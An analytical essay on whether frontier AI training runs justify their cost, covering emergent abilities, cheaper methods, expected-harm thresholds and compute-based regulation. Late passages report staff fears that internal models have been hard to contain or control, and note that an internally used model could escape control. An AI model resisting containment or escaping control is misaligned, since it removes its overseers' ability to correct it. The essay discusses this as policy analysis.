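Whether a larger training run is worth its cost depends mostly on the steady gains. A developer that can count on them needs only a small chance of an emergent ability to justify the run, but it needs good odds if it is relying on that ability. Counting experiments as part of the run's cost raises the odds needed, although some of what a company learns from them will also help later models.

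The history of large runs is weak evidence about the real probability of success. One could count GPT-3 and GPT-4 as successes, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 as failures, and Claude Mythos Preview as a partial success, which makes two or three successes out of five. Someone who began with no opinion and saw two successes in five would assign a 90% probability to the true rate being between 15% and 73%. With three successes, the range is 27% to 85%. Most of the thresholds in the table fall within both ranges, so a developer cannot tell from the record whether the true rate is above or below them.

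Even those ranges are too narrow, because they assume the runs are independent and have the same odds. GPT-3 and GPT-4 used around 70 to 100 times the compute of the models before them, and few developers can afford another increase that large. The list of 137 emergent abilities doesn't help estimate the odds either, because it counts tasks rather than runs, and most of the tasks would earn a company nothing.

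The early successes were also cheap. GPT-3 cost $5 million to train, so a 0.5% chance of an ability worth $1 billion was enough for the expected value to cover the cost. A developer who spends $2 billion for a 20% chance of gaining $10 billion is making a very different bet, even if large runs still surprise people as often as they did in 2020.

### Cheaper ways to the same ability

A developer also has to ask whether it could get the ability for less. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was once an example of what only a model with 175 billion parameters could do. In February 2023, Meta's *LLaMA* paper reported 46.9% for a model with 13 billion. Meta trained that model on 1 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule takes about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. The smaller model also costs far less to run because it has less than a thirteenth of the parameters.

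So the ability did not need GPT-3's size or compute. But LLaMA-13B came almost three years later, after DeepMind had shown that developers were training large models on too little text. In 2020 nobody knew the more efficient method, and a company that waited for it would have gone almost three years without the ability.

Waiting saves a great deal of money. If algorithms cut the compute needed threefold in a year and chips give 1.49 times the performance per dollar, a result that costs $2 billion today would cost about $450 million a year later. The developer has to weigh that saving against what it would earn from being first. As leads get shorter, a developer earns less from reaching an ability early, though it may also fear losing its customers if it is late.

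Better methods sometimes improve a model more than added size does. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably carry out more than six steps of a simple task in one go when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. R1 is V3 with a little further training, so nearly all of the difference came from teaching the model to reason and letting it write more.

Larger models did, however, keep going for longer than small ones, and one cheaper alternative did not achieve this. When the researchers asked small models the same question many times and took the most common answer, the number of steps hardly increased.

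Money could also go into many small experiments instead of one large run. To some extent it already does, since experiments take most of the research budget. Lourie and colleagues want to make them much cheaper by testing designs on models small enough to train in under an hour on a single chip. If experiments take 90% of a company's research compute, cutting their cost by a third would save three times the price of the final run. The method is meant for comparing model designs on fixed data and may not work for choosing the data, which has produced many of the gains in small models.

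Most of these methods supplement scale as well as replacing it. Lohn expected the tricks that raised GPT-4's programming score to raise a larger model's score too. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2024 to increases in scale. If a better method helps a large model as much as a small one, a developer will want both, but it makes sense to try the method first because a failed experiment costs much less than a failed training run.

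### When the new ability is harmful

So far the worst outcome has been a wasted run. But an ability that nobody foresaw could also be dangerous, as Ganguli and colleagues warned. If a run has a probability q of causing harm worth h, it benefits society as a whole only if

pv > c + qh

Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and would return $10 billion if it succeeds. It breaks even on average if the chance of success is 20%. If the run also carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $5 billion, and the break-even chance rises to 70%. A developer that would not have to pay for the harm still breaks even at 20%. If the chance of success is between 20% and 70%, the developer can expect to profit from a run that makes the world worse off on average.

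Customers and the public keep much of the benefit of a new technology, which has the opposite effect. If the ability were worth $40 billion to society instead of $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 17.5%, and a company that looked only at its own profit might be too cautious. The disagreement about restraint is therefore largely about q and h, which are harder to estimate when a new ability is hard to predict.

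The same skill can also be both useful and dangerous. An AI model that finds and exploits software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who use them to attack. A developer cannot train such a model to have the useful ability without the dangerous one, though it can control who uses the model.

Laws in the European Union and California use training compute as a legal threshold, but neither forbids training runs above it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

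Compute is a convenient test because a developer knows it before training starts, when nobody yet knows the model's abilities. But it is a poor measure of those abilities. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was above both thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 used less than a hundredth of the compute and was below both, yet it scored higher on Epoch AI's index. Compute also becomes a worse measure as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 10^25 in two years. European officials can also designate a model below their threshold, but they first have to find out what it can do.

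Some people inside the companies want to go further than these laws. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop.

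Staff opinion, like a share price, reflects what people believe, and people may worry too much about systems they work on every day. But these employees have seen models that outsiders have not, and many of them would lose money if their company slowed down. If they are right, some of the danger already exists and does not depend on what the next run might produce.

Six days earlier the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The group counted more than 1,000 signatures in its newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026), and The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want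 AI to develop faster. They may agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings but disagree about how dangerous the next training run would be.

OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The second point is fair, because a model used only by its developer can still escape control or speed up the building of its successor. That is a reason to decide before training, rather than at release, whether the gains justify the risk.

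Developers also make a broader defence based on competition. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have companies that care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This argument works only if the others would advance at much the same pace regardless, but a leading company's progress helps them move faster. Rivals copy its methods, train on its models' outputs and use its results to raise money. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they may build models that each would have preferred nobody to build. This is a reason for rules that bind all developers at once, which each could accept without falling behind its competitors.

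Developers also say that defenders need the most capable models, which is why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could fix their own software first. The value of this depends on how long the head start lasts. Anthropic's Opus 5 nearly matched that class of model on general ability in under four months. If rivals and then freely downloadable models follow as quickly, defenders have months to repair software that took decades to write. They can do this for flaws they know about and can patch. To protect against other dangers, such as models helping someone make a biological weapon, defenders would need vaccines, equipment and trained staff, which a better model cannot put in place within a few months.
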